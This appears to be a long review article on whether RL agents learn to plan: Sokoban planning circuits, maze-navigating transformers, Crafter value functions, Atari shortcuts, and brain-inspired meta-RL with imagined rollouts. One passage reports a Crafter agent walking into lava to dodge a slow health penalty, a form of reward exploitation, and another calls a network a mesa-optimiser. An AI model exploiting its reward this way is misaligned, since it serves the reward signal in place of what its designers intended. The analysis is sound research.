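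The arrows tended to grow outwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they met, which computer scientists call *bidirectional search*. If each end grows by one square per tick, the two ends of a 12-square route meet after 6 ticks, while growth from one end would take 12. Sokoban suits bidirectional search because the boxes and targets are obvious places to start. The network also extended several routes during the same tick, whereas standard search programs extend one position at a time.

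Bush and colleagues then altered the game in ways that never happen in training. When they added a wall across a planned route, the network formed a new route around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the network adopted the shortcut in some levels but not others. When they removed the agent from the board, arrows still formed between boxes and targets, though in some cases they later faded.

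These examples come from levels made by hand to illustrate the patterns, so they don't establish how often the network revises a bad plan. More systematic measurements also suggest that it improves its plans. Over 15 ticks of thinking time at the start of 1,000 levels, the decoded arrows became steadily better at predicting what the agent later did. Taufeeque and colleagues found faster improvement while the agent walked in circles. On hard levels, the F1 score rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during these cycles and by 0.60 at comparable moments outside them.

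Bush and colleagues also built levels around the sealed corridor described earlier, varying its length. The agent solved at least half of the levels with two-square corridors without any thinking steps. It needed two thinking steps to solve at least half with ten-square corridors, and three with fourteen-square ones. The decoded arrows suggested that longer corridors took more steps because the agent planned its path backwards from the far end. In the longest corridors, the arrows first led the agent straight into the nearest box, which would have pushed the box onto the target at the entrance. When the path from the far end reached the entrance, the first arrow changed so that the agent pushed the box out of the way.

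The network changes its first move because of a consequence many moves away, and takes longer to do so when the consequence is further away. This is hard to explain as a fixed response to the layout.

The arrows appeared early in training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network after every million of the first 50 million transitions. The copies with more accurate arrows also solved more extra levels when given thinking steps. In the FAR.AI agent, most of the benefit from thinking steps emerged within the first 70 million of two billion training steps. Many abilities improve early in training, so the arrows and the benefit from thinking steps appearing together is only weak evidence that one causes the other.

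### Changing the plan from outside

Interventions provide stronger evidence. A probe gives each direction a score w·g, where g is the list of 32 numbers for the square and w is the probe's list of weights for that direction. Adding w to g raises the score by |w|². If the agent uses the pattern of activity that the probe reads, this should insert an arrow into its plan.

Bush and colleagues made 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short route or a long one, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short route or a long one. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They then added the pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random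 patterns of similar size.

| Layer altered | Agent takes long path | Control | Box takes long route | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The controls succeeded surprisingly often, perhaps because almost any large disturbance on the short route can divert the agent from it. The result for boxes in layer 1 is therefore not very impressive, but the other results are far above the controls. After the intervention, the decoded plans also changed to show the whole long route, although the researchers had inserted only its first arrow.

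In another experiment, they used 200 levels in which the agent always sealed a corridor unless it had thinking steps. Inserting an arrow at the corridor entrance or on the nearby box let the agent solve many of these levels without those steps. The arrow apparently gave the network information it would otherwise have needed several more ticks to compute.

These levels were simple and hand-made, but Taufeeque and colleagues tried to redirect individual moves on standard hard levels. They succeeded for 49.3% of box pushes and 7.1% of the agent's own steps. Many of the failed box redirections would have got the box stuck. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without getting the box stuck, the rate for boxes rose to 82.5%. When they forced a poor plan on the agent and then stopped interfering, it usually switched to a better one.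 The agent therefore doesn't follow every direction inserted into its memory. This is what we would expect if it evaluates them, though a simple learned rule against pushing boxes into walls could explain some of the results.

Despite these results, the same researchers concluded in 2024, with low confidence, that the network does not search. By search they meant generating several plans, predicting the outcome of each, and picking the one with the highest value. They had looked for a value attached to each plan and found none. But Bush and colleagues described the process as a search because of the way the arrows grew and changed. Settling the question required working out how the network produces the arrows.

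### The circuit that draws the paths

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, did much of this for the same FAR.AI network and found that they didn't need probes. Each layer outputs 32 numbers for every square of the board. Any one of these numbers, taken across all squares, forms a map of the board called a channel. Of the 96 channels in the three layers, 59 hold paths. In a "down" channel for boxes, for example, a high value at a square means the agent will push a box down from there.

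To confirm this, the researchers erased the information that channels carried over from earlier ticks, so the network had to recompute it from the current picture and the other channels. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing only 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not fully explain the difference. Changing the box channels directly also redirected the agent in 86.3% of cases.

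Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover the more distant future. This lets the network store two plans for the same square. If one box must cross a square going right and another must cross it later going down, a long-term channel holds "down" until the first box has passed, and then the value moves to a short-term channel.

The researchers next looked at the weights that connect the channels. These are arranged in *kernels*, small grids of weights that determine how much each nearby square contributes to a square's new value. Different kernels start paths, extend them and settle conflicts between them.

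Consider five squares in a row, with a box on the first, a wall on the third and a target on the fifth. In a simplified version of the circuit, the network would proceed as follows:

1. Kernels that read the picture activate "right" at the box and at the fourth square, from which a push to the right would put a box on the target.
2. Extension kernels lengthen both paths, forwards from the box and backwards from the target.
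3. The wall produces a negative value in the "right" channel.
4. The extension kernels carry this negative value back along the path to the box and weaken "right" there.
5. If "down" is also active at the box, it is now the stronger of the two and suppresses "right". A path that goes around the wall can take over.

The forward kernel for "right" adds activity one square to the right, where a push to the right would move the box, so the weights encode what the action does. Other kernels let a path turn a corner, but they are weaker, so the network tends to extend a path straight ahead until something blocks it.

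In the last step, the short-term channels for different directions compete at each square by inhibiting each other. The researchers tested this in a level with two equally good routes, right then down or down then right. Both routes were active at first, but one soon gained a slight lead and shut off the other. When the researchers set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

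This does much to resolve the disagreement about search. The network builds pieces of several paths at once, and the strength of activity at each square serves as a rough value for the next move. Obstacles lower this value and targets raise it. The network doesn't seem to generate complete plans and score each one, which may be why the 2024 probes found no such scores.

This value is unusual because it ignores the penalty for each step. The network usually chooses shorter routes only because their two ends meet sooner and the completed path then suppresses the alternatives. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

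They also used their account to change what the network could do. It was trained on boards of ten by ten squares, including the outer walls, and on much larger boards long paths tended to fade. Multiplying the extension kernels by 1.4 kept the paths stable, and the agent solved a level of 40 by 40 squares. Being able to predict the effect of changing the weights makes their account much more convincing than examples alone would. The main features of the circuit also appeared in four other networks they trained from different random starting points.

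Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a *mesa-optimiser*. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* introduced this term for a trained system that itself searches for solutions according to an internal objective. The label seems fair if connecting boxes to targets counts as an objective. But that objective is implicit in how the paths grow and compete. The researchers inferred it from the circuit and did not find it represented anywhere as a goal.

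By Bush and colleagues' definition, the network plans. It forms sequences of future moves, these control its behaviour, and it drops some of them because of where they would lead. The evidence for this last ability, evaluation, is the weakest of the three, but negative values travelling back from obstacles provide a mechanism for it. The network also has a partial world model. It predicts where a push will take a box and which squares are blocked, but nobody has found it predicting complete future boards.

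### How far the result extends

DRC learned to plan without being programmed to, but its design suits planning in Sokoban unusually well. The network's memory has a place for every square, and its kernels connect neighbouring squares, just as a push moves a box to a neighbouring square. The LSTM agent, whose memory had no such layout, solved far fewer levels and gained nothing from thinking steps.

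Bush and colleagues made the same checks on other networks. After 100 million transitions, DRC(9,1) solved 94.2% of unseen ordinary levels, and thinking steps let it solve 5.3% more medium levels. The figures for DRC(1,9) were 84.9% and 0.8%. Using probes, they found both kinds of arrow in each network, and interventions changed what the agents did. A ResNet agent, which has no memory and so had to start again at every move, also appeared to plan. The box routes took shape over roughly its first ten layers, and the agent's own path over several more.

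The whole Sokoban board is visible, so an agent doesn't need memory to find out anything about the level. The DRC agents use memory to continue a computation from one move to the next.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the agent's limits on larger and stranger levels. They replaced the network's output layer, which only accepts boards of the original size, with one based on their probes. The altered agent solved 64 of 484 levels that were both taller and wider than the training boards, including some with more than four boxes. It also solved long zigzag levels of up to 15 by 15 squares but none of 16 by 16 or larger, however long it had to think. Even on small boards it made odd mistakes. In one level, it kept trying to push two boxes onto the same target until time ran out.

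Evidence from other games is more limited. Guez and colleagues found that DRC agents also did well in several puzzle and arcade games, but those tests measured only performance. Bush and colleagues report preliminary signs of planning in Mini PacMan, which is also played on a grid. They consider it an open question whether an agent with a generic design can learn to plan in a generic environment.

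Sokoban levels also share the same rules, though their walls differ. This matters for meta-reinforcement learning because the outer loop could build the effect of a push into the extension kernels once, leaving the inner loop only to find a route on a board it can see. The agent can therefore plan without much learning to learn. If boxes slid until they hit something in some levels but not in others, the agent would have to discover which rule applied and extend its paths accordingly. But its existing kernels always extend a path in the same way, and its training never rewarded it for learning a new rule. The closest any of these experiments came to changing the rules was adding a wall in the middle of a level, but the agent could see the wall and had already learned that boxes can't pass through walls.

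## Networks that learn maps and rules, with no sign of step-by-step planning

An agent in an unfamiliar maze, unlike a Sokoban player, has to work out the layout from its earlier steps. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From memories to maps*, studied a small network that does this well. The network formed something like a map of each new environment, but they found no sign that it searched the map for a route when choosing a move.

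### A transformer in unfamiliar mazes

The network was a three-layer transformer trained on two families of environments, 5 × 5 grids and tree-shaped mazes that fork repeatedly. Each tree maze had 127 locations, which matches a tree with seven levels where each level has twice as many locations as the one before (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 64).

For each decision, the network received a record of earlier exploration in the same environment and a query that gave the agent's current location. The record was the network's only source of information about a new maze. The network was a transformer, which processes its input as a series of *tokens*. Each step of exploration was a memory token, and the query was another token. A mechanism called *attention* lets tokens draw on information from other tokens in every layer.

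In the outer loop, Fang and Rajan trained the network to predict the best action for each training query, much as Lee and colleagues had done, rather than using reinforcement learning. The network still had to work out from its record where the reward was, but it never had to explore or learn by trial and error which behaviour leads to reward. The study is therefore better evidence about training across many tasks than about training by reward.

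Fang and Rajan then tested the network in new environments with unfamiliar observations. In more than 60% of tests, it took shortcuts that did not appear in its record, compared with 2% by chance. Its internal states came to mirror the layout of each environment, and environments with quite different observations produced similar internal maps. Psychologists have treated shortcuts as a sign of a mental map since Edward Tolman's work with rats in the 1940s, so by their standard the network had one.

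### Looking for values and for route search

An agent could use such a record to learn values that rise towards the reward. Fang and Rajan tried to decode such values from the network's activity. In the tree maze, the decoded values extended only two or three steps from the reward. The reward is six steps from the entrance and up to twelve from the end of another branch, so these values can't guide most of the agent's choices.

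This evidence isn't conclusive, because a decoder can miss information that the network stores in an unexpected form, as happened with the first probes for values in the Sokoban network.

The other standard method is to search for a route. A search has to pass through the locations between the agent and the reward, whichever end it starts from. Fang and Rajan therefore blocked the network's attention to memories from the middle of the route. This did not disrupt its decisions, so it did not seem to be tracing the route step by step as it chose. They concluded that the network used neither standard model-free learning nor standard model-based planning, and they dispute the model-based interpretation of earlier results on the two-step task.

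*Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) shows that a simplified transformer block can run two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, SARSA and actor-critic, in its activations. Transformers trained to mimic a teacher that used such an algorithm learned the algorithm itself. In contrast, Fang and Rajan's network only had to match the best action, so it could have learned any method that produced that action.

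It may also have had too little computation for a long search. If a search extended a route by one step per layer, three layers would cover only three steps. By comparison, the main Sokoban network has nine layer updates per move.

### A bearing in the grid and marked memories in the tree

In the grid, the network computes the angle from the agent to the goal and moves the agent in roughly that direction. If the goal is three cells east and one cell north, the angle is about 18° north of east, so the agent should go east. In an open grid, every move towards the goal shortens the remaining route, so the positions of the agent and the goal are enough to choose a move. This explains how the network can take a shortcut it has never seen.

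An angle is little help in the tree, where the ends of two branches may be close together on a drawing but twelve steps apart along the branches. The tree has a different regularity, which is that the correct move from almost every location is back towards the entrance. The agent needs to choose between left and right at only 6 of the 127 locations, the forks on the way from the entrance to the reward.

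The network marks the memories that lie on the critical path. When choosing a direction, it retrieves the marked memories, which show whether the current location is on the path and which way to turn. The marks are intermediate results that the network stores alongside its raw experience.

### Planning or looking up a result

To mark the right memories, the network has to combine separate steps of exploration into a route, which requires information about where each passage leads. It does this in the memory tokens, but Fang and Rajan count only work in the query token as happening at decision time. By that definition, the agent looks up a result when it acts, which is closer to background planning. Brains may also prepare some decisions in advance, for example when the hippocampus replays past experience.

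The boundary between the two kinds of work is somewhat arbitrary. If the memory tokens never draw on the query, a programmer could have the computer either process each memory once and keep the result, or reprocess the entire record before every move. The agent would behave identically, but in the second case all the marking would happen just before it acts. It would be odd if this choice determined whether the agent plans.

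It seems more useful to ask whether the agent considers possible actions and evaluates them by their predicted consequences, as Bush and colleagues require. The Sokoban network does something like this when a route that runs into a wall weakens and another replaces it. No one has found anything comparable in Fang and Rajan's network. The marks record which way to go, and the agent can use them without predicting what would happen if it went the other way.

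Comparing routes was of little use in either environment. A tree has only one route without backtracking between any two locations, and in an open grid all the direct routes are equally long. Marking a single path in advance works only because the network can learn where the reward is before it has to act. If it received the destination only with the query, it would need to prepare for every possible destination or work out a route at that point. Mazes with loops, in which a passage closes at the last moment, would be a harder test of whether this kind of training can lead to planning.

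### Maps in agents that learned from reward

Agents that learn from reward can also develop map-like activity. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) cite earlier evidence of such maps in model-free navigation agents. More recently, in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, Li and Liu (2025) trained a recurrent agent on thousands of 10 × 10 mazes, using meta-RL combined with an evolutionary algorithm. The agent saw only the 3 × 3 cells around it. Each time it reached the goal, it returned to the start with its memory intact.

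In 10,000 new mazes, the agent reached the goal 96% of the time, and its final routes were close to the shortest possible. Li and Liu compared the network's activity with the shapes of the agent's routes. The ten strongest shared patterns each had a correlation above 0.8, and the activity appeared to encode direction and distance. Disturbing the parts of the activity most closely tied to these patterns doubled the length of the agent's routes and halved its success rate.

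Li and Liu describe this as a world model. Disturbing the activity showed that the agent relies on it. But direction and distance describe the present situation, and an agent that simply followed a bearing would rely on them just as much. The experiments did not test whether the network predicts where an untried move would lead.

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) reports similar behaviour in a survival game with a new map in every episode. The recurrent agents first explored in widening loops, then returned directly to places where they had found food. The researchers call this "planning-like", which fairly describes what they observed. In large arenas, the agents did better when training also required them to report their own position, so their sense of place did not come from reward alone.

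### What an agent's value estimates reveal about Crafter

In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) looked for knowledge of rules instead of routes. They used Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft with a new map in every episode. The player gathers materials, makes tools and tries to stay alive. Each of the 22 achievements earns a reward of 1 the first time the player completes it in an episode. The player also receives 0.1 for each unit of health gained and −0.1 for each unit lost.

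The agent had no memory and learned through PPO, a widely used model-free algorithm. PPO trains a policy alongside a *critic*, which estimates future reward and helps improve the policy. After training the agent for 10 billion steps, Naderi and colleagues froze the critic and checked how its estimates changed when they altered the agent's observation.

Mining a diamond, for instance, requires an iron pickaxe. The researchers took 3,483 situations from just before the agent mined its first diamond in an episode and made four versions of each: one with both the pickaxe and diamonds, one with only the pickaxe, one with only diamonds, and one with neither. Stone replaced the missing diamonds, and everything else stayed the same. A critic that has learned the rule should give the highest value to the version with both.

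| Rule | Version that should have the highest value | Situations | Correct | Random ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining a diamond takes an iron pickaxe | Diamond and iron pickaxe | 3,483 | 95.6% | 25% |
| Mining iron takes a stone pickaxe | Iron and stone pickaxe | 6,567 | 87.7% | 25% |
| A plant is edible only when ripe | Ripe plant | 1,883 | 99.3% | 50% |

The researchers changed the input directly, so the results show that these features affect the critic's estimates and aren't merely correlated with them. The maps were also new, so the critic could not have memorised the situations.

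The first two tests don't quite establish that the critic has learned that one item is useless without the other. A critic that simply added 0.5 for any diamond and 0.2 for any iron pickaxe would also give the highest estimate to the version with both. This explanation is less likely because extra items in the agent's inventory generally lower the critic's estimate. When Naderi and colleagues swapped inventories between early and late moments of the same episode, the later inventory lowered the estimate at both moments in 89.1% of episodes.

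Their test for water avoids the problem by comparing differences. They measured how much the presence of water raised the estimate, and expected the largest increase when the agent was low on both health and water. This was true in 82.3% of situations, and in 83.2% for the corresponding food test. Fixed bonuses for separate features could not produce that pattern.

The effect of inventory makes sense for an agent without memory, because each achievement is rewarded only once and an agent with many tools has probably collected most of the available rewards. But the resulting values can conflict with the rules of the game. Mining stone requires a wooden pickaxe, yet the critic typically gives a lower value to a situation with stone and a wooden pickaxe than to one with stone and no pickaxe. That may well be right as a forecast of total reward, since an agent without a pickaxe is usually at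 the start of an episode, with most of its rewards still to come. A critic's ordering of situations can therefore reflect how rewards are distributed over an episode better than it reflects the rules.

The agent may also have had less foresight than its behaviour suggested. In 69% of episodes it died by walking into lava, nearly always when its food, water or energy was down to two units or fewer. Dying this way carried no penalty, whereas dying slowly of hunger or thirst would have cost it reward through lost health. Naderi and colleagues suggest that the agent recognised that its health was about to decline. However, training would also reinforce entering lava as a direct response to low supplies, because doing so had avoided losses in earlier episodes. A penalty of 2 for dying stopped the behaviour.

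### Knowing what a situation is worth and knowing what comes next

A critic could rank states perfectly by value without having a world model. It may have learned that a reward usually follows when the agent faces a diamond and has an iron pickaxe, without representing which of the 17 actions mines the diamond, what the square looks like afterwards, or that the diamond ends up in the inventory. The critic doesn't receive an action as input, and its estimate averages over whatever the policy is likely to do, so the estimate can't specify what would follow from each possible action.

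The critic also plays no direct part in choosing actions after training, because the policy does that. The experiments show that training produced detailed knowledge of which situations lead to reward, and that this knowledge reflects several rules of the game. They did not test whether the policy predicts anything.

Values for individual actions come closer to a world model, but they don't always determine the next state. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maze with a single goal, where a cell d steps from the goal has value γᵈ. If γ = 0.9, two cells that are each two steps from the goal are both worth 0.81. A move into either cell is worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, so the move's value doesn't determine which cell it leads to.

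A second goal can settle the matter. If it is five steps from A and three from B, a move into A is worth 0.9⁶ = 0.53 with respect to that goal, and a move into B is worth 0.9⁴ = 0.66. Someone who knows the agent's values for both goals can now tell the moves apart. The underlying equation is

Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s′, g) + γV(s′, g)],

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. Q is the value of taking action a in state s when the goal is g, r is the reward for arriving in s′, and V is the value of continuing from there. Reinforcement learning normally uses experience of P, the transition probabilities, to learn Q. Letcher and colleagues run the calculation in reverse and solve for P.

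How many goals this takes depends on the environment. If an action taken in a given state always has the same result, one goal is enough for almost any reward function that varies freely across states, though not for every maze with a single rewarded cell. Randomness makes the problem harder because an action's value can fit more than one set of outcomes. Ignoring discounting, an action worth 0.5 might lead to a state worth 0.5, or with equal probability to a state worth 1 or a state worth 0. In general, the agent then needs values for at least as many suitable goals as there are states, but fewer are enough if each action can lead to only a few states.

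Letcher and colleagues also recovered models from trained agents, including one that had learned to move a simulated two-joint arm to just four positions. The agent's value estimates were quite inaccurate, but the model extracted from them predicted the arm's movements almost perfectly. They then trained new policies entirely inside this model. These policies did nearly as well as possible on goals the original agent had never pursued, including reaching a particular speed. Across networks of different sizes, agents that performed better also had more accurate implicit models, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

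This extends the proofs about capable agents to a more common kind of training, in which agents learn values for a range of simple goals. Here too, the experimenters, not the agent, extracted and used the model.

The results don't settle what the Crafter agent has learned. They require estimates of the value of actions, but PPO's critic estimates only the value of states. They also don't cover environments the agent only partly observes, such as Crafter or an unfamiliar maze.

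### High scores that depend on the wrong cue

The Crafter critic has learned several rules along with a crude heuristic. Other competent agents seem to rely mostly on such heuristics. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested agents on Atari games they had made easier. They reasoned that added difficulty could explain an agent's failure on a harder version of a game, but not on an easier one.

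In Pong, a simple form of table tennis, the computer opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so the paddle's position is a good guide to the ball's. Earlier work had found that agents rely on the opponent's paddle to return the ball. In one of the modified versions, the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent, and the agents play worse even though the ball moves as before. Maps of which parts of the screen influence an agent would not have revealed this reliance, because they highlight the ball as well as both paddles.

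The researchers compared agents with people on 15 modified games, including a road-crossing game in which all the cars had stopped. Human players improved on 13. The agents' scores dropped sharply on most of the 15, and even IMPALA, one of the more robust types, lost more than half its performance on 10. Agents that received a list of objects instead of raw images coped with colour changes but still struggled with most changes to the game itself, so unfamiliar images can't be the whole explanation.

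Each of these agents trained on one game, in which the opponent always behaved the same way, so relying on the paddle didn't lower their scores. Training across many versions of Pong with different opponents would penalise that shortcut, though it might not remove others. The study is good evidence that high scores don't require an accurate model of the game, but it provides little evidence about agents trained on many tasks.

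Becoming more competent doesn't necessarily get rid of shortcuts. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), a language model learned through reinforcement learning to answer factual questions using web search, and its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75%. It also learned to treat an irrelevant cue as a reason to search, even on mathematics problems. The model made little progress with a second tool, which ran Python code, and formed no such association for that tool.

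### Poor maps and accurate maps poorly used

Networks that learn to continue sequences of moves are a useful comparison, although most are not reinforcement learning agents. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 transformers on records of chess games and then tried to trick them into illegal moves. One of them, trained on 10 million random games, made an illegal move in 17% of games when its opponent played the moves the network predicted as most likely. That rose to 97% when the opponent chose legal moves to provoke a mistake.

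None of the 24 networks was reliable, and the board positions that probes decoded from them mostly had no effect on their moves. When the opponent chose moves that made the decoded board as inaccurate as possible, the same network made illegal moves in 54% of games, compared with 67% against random play. If it had been using the decoded board to choose its moves, making that board less accurate should have led to more illegal moves. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studied language models that act as agents in grid worlds. Probes identified the contents of only about 70% of cells, and their accuracy fell after the model had reasoned about its move.

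Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested networks by giving them a little new information and observing how they generalised from it. A network that has learned the true state of a board game should treat two positions differently whenever the boards differ. Networks trained on Othello instead tended to treat different boards alike if the legal next moves were the same. Vafa, Chang and colleagues concluded that such networks behave as though they had learned task-specific heuristics rather than a model of the world.

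But mistakes of this kind don't always mean that the map is bad. In 2024, Vafa and other colleagues trained transformers to predict the turns of taxi rides through Manhattan. The most accurate one, which had learned from random routes, made legal turns 99% of the time, but the street map they reconstructed from its output was a tangle. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas looked inside this network in *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) and found an accurate map.

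They could decode the taxi's current position almost perfectly. When they changed the encoded position to a different intersection near the destination, the network made the correct turn for the new position in 93% of cases, compared with 8% when they inserted random intersections. To test whether the network knew where each street led, they inserted an intersection, supplied a move, and checked which intersection became more active next. The correct intersection ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%. By this test, the network has a world model in the strict sense.

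The network made errors when it lost track of its position. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activity, and on long rides far from the destination, the signal for the current intersection weakened until the signal for another could replace it. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%. The overlap was greatest between intersections with the same legal moves, so many of these mix-ups did not lead to an illegal turn. A network can therefore group intersections this way and still have an accurate world model, although Vafa, Chang and colleagues had taken such grouping as a sign that the model was missing.

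Although the network has a map, it appears to choose turns by the direction of the destination, much like Fang and Rajan's network in the grid. One pattern of activity encodes this direction and makes turns towards the destination more likely. When Beckmann and colleagues removed the pattern, the turns remained legal, but the taxi rarely reached distant destinations. When they fixed the encoded direction, the taxi followed it. They found no sign that the network searches through the streets ahead.

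A network can also develop a compass without much of a map. Beckmann and colleagues examined a network of the same size that had learned from noisy versions of the shortest routes. Its compass was nearly as accurate as that of the network trained on random routes, with a typical error of 23° compared with 18°. But the researchers could reliably decode only 17% of intersections, compared with 99.6% for the random-route network, and could recover where a street led in 12% of cases, compared with 89%. When they kept forcing the taxi off course, it reached its destination in 0.2% of rides, compared with 63% for the random-route network. Efficient routes rarely include wrong turns, so a network that learns only from efficient routes gets little information about where wrong turns lead.

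## Agents given a simulator that learn when to use it, and comparisons with brains

A network that has a map may never learn to search it, so some researchers build a simulator of the future into the agent and let reinforcement learning determine when the agent uses it. Most of them want to explain how people and animals plan, and their designs came from a theory about the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain.

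### The prefrontal cortex as an inner loop

In the standard account of how brains learn from reward, dopamine-releasing cells signal whether a reward was larger or smaller than expected. This signal, the *reward prediction error*, gradually strengthens the connections behind actions that turned out well. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018), with colleagues at DeepMind, pointed out two findings that fit this account poorly. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex track recent actions and rewards and update the value of each option from trial to trial, as if running their own learning algorithm. Dopamine signals also sometimes reflect knowledge of how a task works, which a system that only strengthens rewarded actions shouldn't have.

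The theory explains both findings with two learning loops. Dopamine drives the outer loop, which slowly adjusts connections in the prefrontal cortex and the deeper brain regions linked to it. These regions form a recurrent network that receives information about recent actions and rewards. Because an animal faces a series of related tasks, the slow training gives this network an inner loop, which learns through changes in its activity.

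To test the theory, Wang and colleagues trained small recurrent networks with a model-free algorithm, froze the weights, and compared the networks with six sets of findings from animals and people, including results from the two-step task. In one of the original experiments, a monkey looked at a target on the left or right of a screen. Only one target gave juice at a time, and the two occasionally swapped roles. Once the monkey discovered that one target's reward had changed, its dopamine cells also responded differently to the other target, before it had experienced that target's new value. The network's prediction errors followed the same pattern because they depended on value estimates from the recurrent network, which had learned that the two targets always swap together.

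The network also adjusted its speed of learning as people do, giving each new outcome more weight when the odds were fluctuating than when they were stable. Its inner loop learned orders of magnitude faster than the outer loop that had trained it. About 37% of its units tracked how changeable the odds were, and suppressing the two units that tracked this most closely slowed its learning.

The networks also reproduced a classic result from 1949, in which monkeys chose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always hid food. After every six trials, the experimenter brought out two new objects. With enough practice, the monkeys needed only one trial to learn which object hid the food, and so did the networks. However, only 14 of the 50 training runs reached the highest level of performance, and the published learning curves show the average of those 14.

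Matches like these show that the theory could be true, but experiments on the brain test it more directly. Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, trained mice to choose between two water spouts whose odds changed every 60 to 80 trials. Over many sessions, the mice got better at following the changes. The researchers used light to block an enzyme that synapses need in order to strengthen, but only in the orbitofrontal cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex. Five mice that received this treatment throughout 30 training sessions learned the task more slowly than five control mice. In mice that had already mastered the task, the same treatment did not stop learning from trial to trial, but shutting down the region's activity impaired it. Learning across sessions therefore depended on changes to connections in this region, while learning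 from trial to trial depended on its activity, as the theory predicts.

*Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics* reports related evidence from rats foraging for food that ran out and returned according to a rule. As the rats learned the rule, activity in their medial prefrontal cortex changed to incorporate it, and this change altered how they learned from rewards.

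This is good evidence for an inner learning system in the prefrontal cortex, but not for planning. A mouse only has to keep track of which spout is currently better, and an agent can do well on the two-step task without looking ahead.

### From brains to larger networks

Some people in AI safety nevertheless argue that if the prefrontal cortex learns in the same way as a meta-RL agent and plans by searching through possible futures, then meta-RL agents should also learn to search once they are large enough. Sharkey's post for Conjecture cites the same analogy in support of its argument.

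Much of the discussion followed *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the DeepMind theory. One commenter objected that the inner learning was "extremely basic RL theory", since any agent that can't see everything relevant has to base its actions on what it has observed so far. Another noted that the results were not evidence about the networks' internal structure, and so not about whether they search. Both objections are right. The experiments showed that the networks adapt, which was to be expected, so the argument that larger networks will plan depends almost entirely on the comparison with the brain.

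That comparison is weak because brains differ from these networks in much more than size. Evolution has shaped their wiring, and animals learn a great deal about their surroundings without any reward. The prefrontal cortex also works with other regions, especially the hippocampus, which is important for memory and navigation. Perhaps the prefrontal cortex plans using a model that the hippocampus learned by some means other than reward. In that case, the prefrontal cortex would be a reward-trained network using a simulator that it did not build.

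### A network that can stop to imagine

Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, built an agent whose main part is a network of 100 recurrent units representing the prefrontal cortex. The agent also has a separate world model, which represents the hippocampus.

The agent moves through a 4 × 4 maze whose edges wrap around, so leaving on one side brings it back on the other. It can see the walls but has to find a hidden goal. Each time it reaches the goal, it receives a reward and restarts from a random cell, with the goal in the same place. An episode lasts 20 simulated seconds. The researchers trained the agent on 8 million episodes drawn from about 270 million possible mazes, so most of the mazes in later tests were new to it.

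At each step, the agent either moves, which takes 400 milliseconds, or performs a rollout, which takes 120. A rollout works as follows:

1. The world model supplies its best guess about where the goal is.
2. The network picks an imaginary move using its current policy.
3. The world model predicts which cell the move leads to, and the network picks its next imaginary move from there.
4. The rollout ends when the agent reaches the goal in imagination or has made eight imaginary moves.
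5. The network receives the list of moves and a signal for whether they reached the goal.

Jensen and colleagues programmed this whole procedure. They also trained the world model directly, by penalising it for wrong predictions about the agent's next cell and the location of the goal. The network had to learn through reinforcement learning when to perform a rollout and what to do with the result. At first, the list of imaginary moves was just another input to the network.

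After training, rollouts made up about 30% of the agent's steps. When the researchers made the agent perform more rollouts before it set off, it reached the goal in fewer moves, and the benefit continued up to at least 15 rollouts. The improvement was much smaller if the network didn't receive their results, so extra processing time alone did not explain it. Banning rollouts reduced the agent's reward, and so did performing the same number at random times.

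The researchers also tested how a single rollout affected the agent's next move. Starting from the same situation, they generated rollouts until they had one that reached the goal and one that didn't. The successful rollout made the agent more likely to take that rollout's first move, and the unsuccessful one made it less likely.

This agent plans by Bush and colleagues' definition, but mostly because its designers supplied the imagined sequences and the predictions. Training on many mazes taught the agent to use the predictions when choosing its moves, and to judge when a prediction was worth the time.

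### Twenty seconds to think and act

Suppose the agent finds the goal after seven moves, which takes 2.8 seconds, and the transfer to a new starting cell takes another 0.4. It has 16.8 seconds left. Without thinking, it needs six moves for each return to the goal, but two rollouts at the start of each return are enough to find a route of four moves. Including the transfer each time, its options are:

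| Rollouts per return | Moves per return | Time per return | Returns in 16.8 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2.80 s | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.24 s | 7 |
| 10 | 4 | 3.20 s | 5 |

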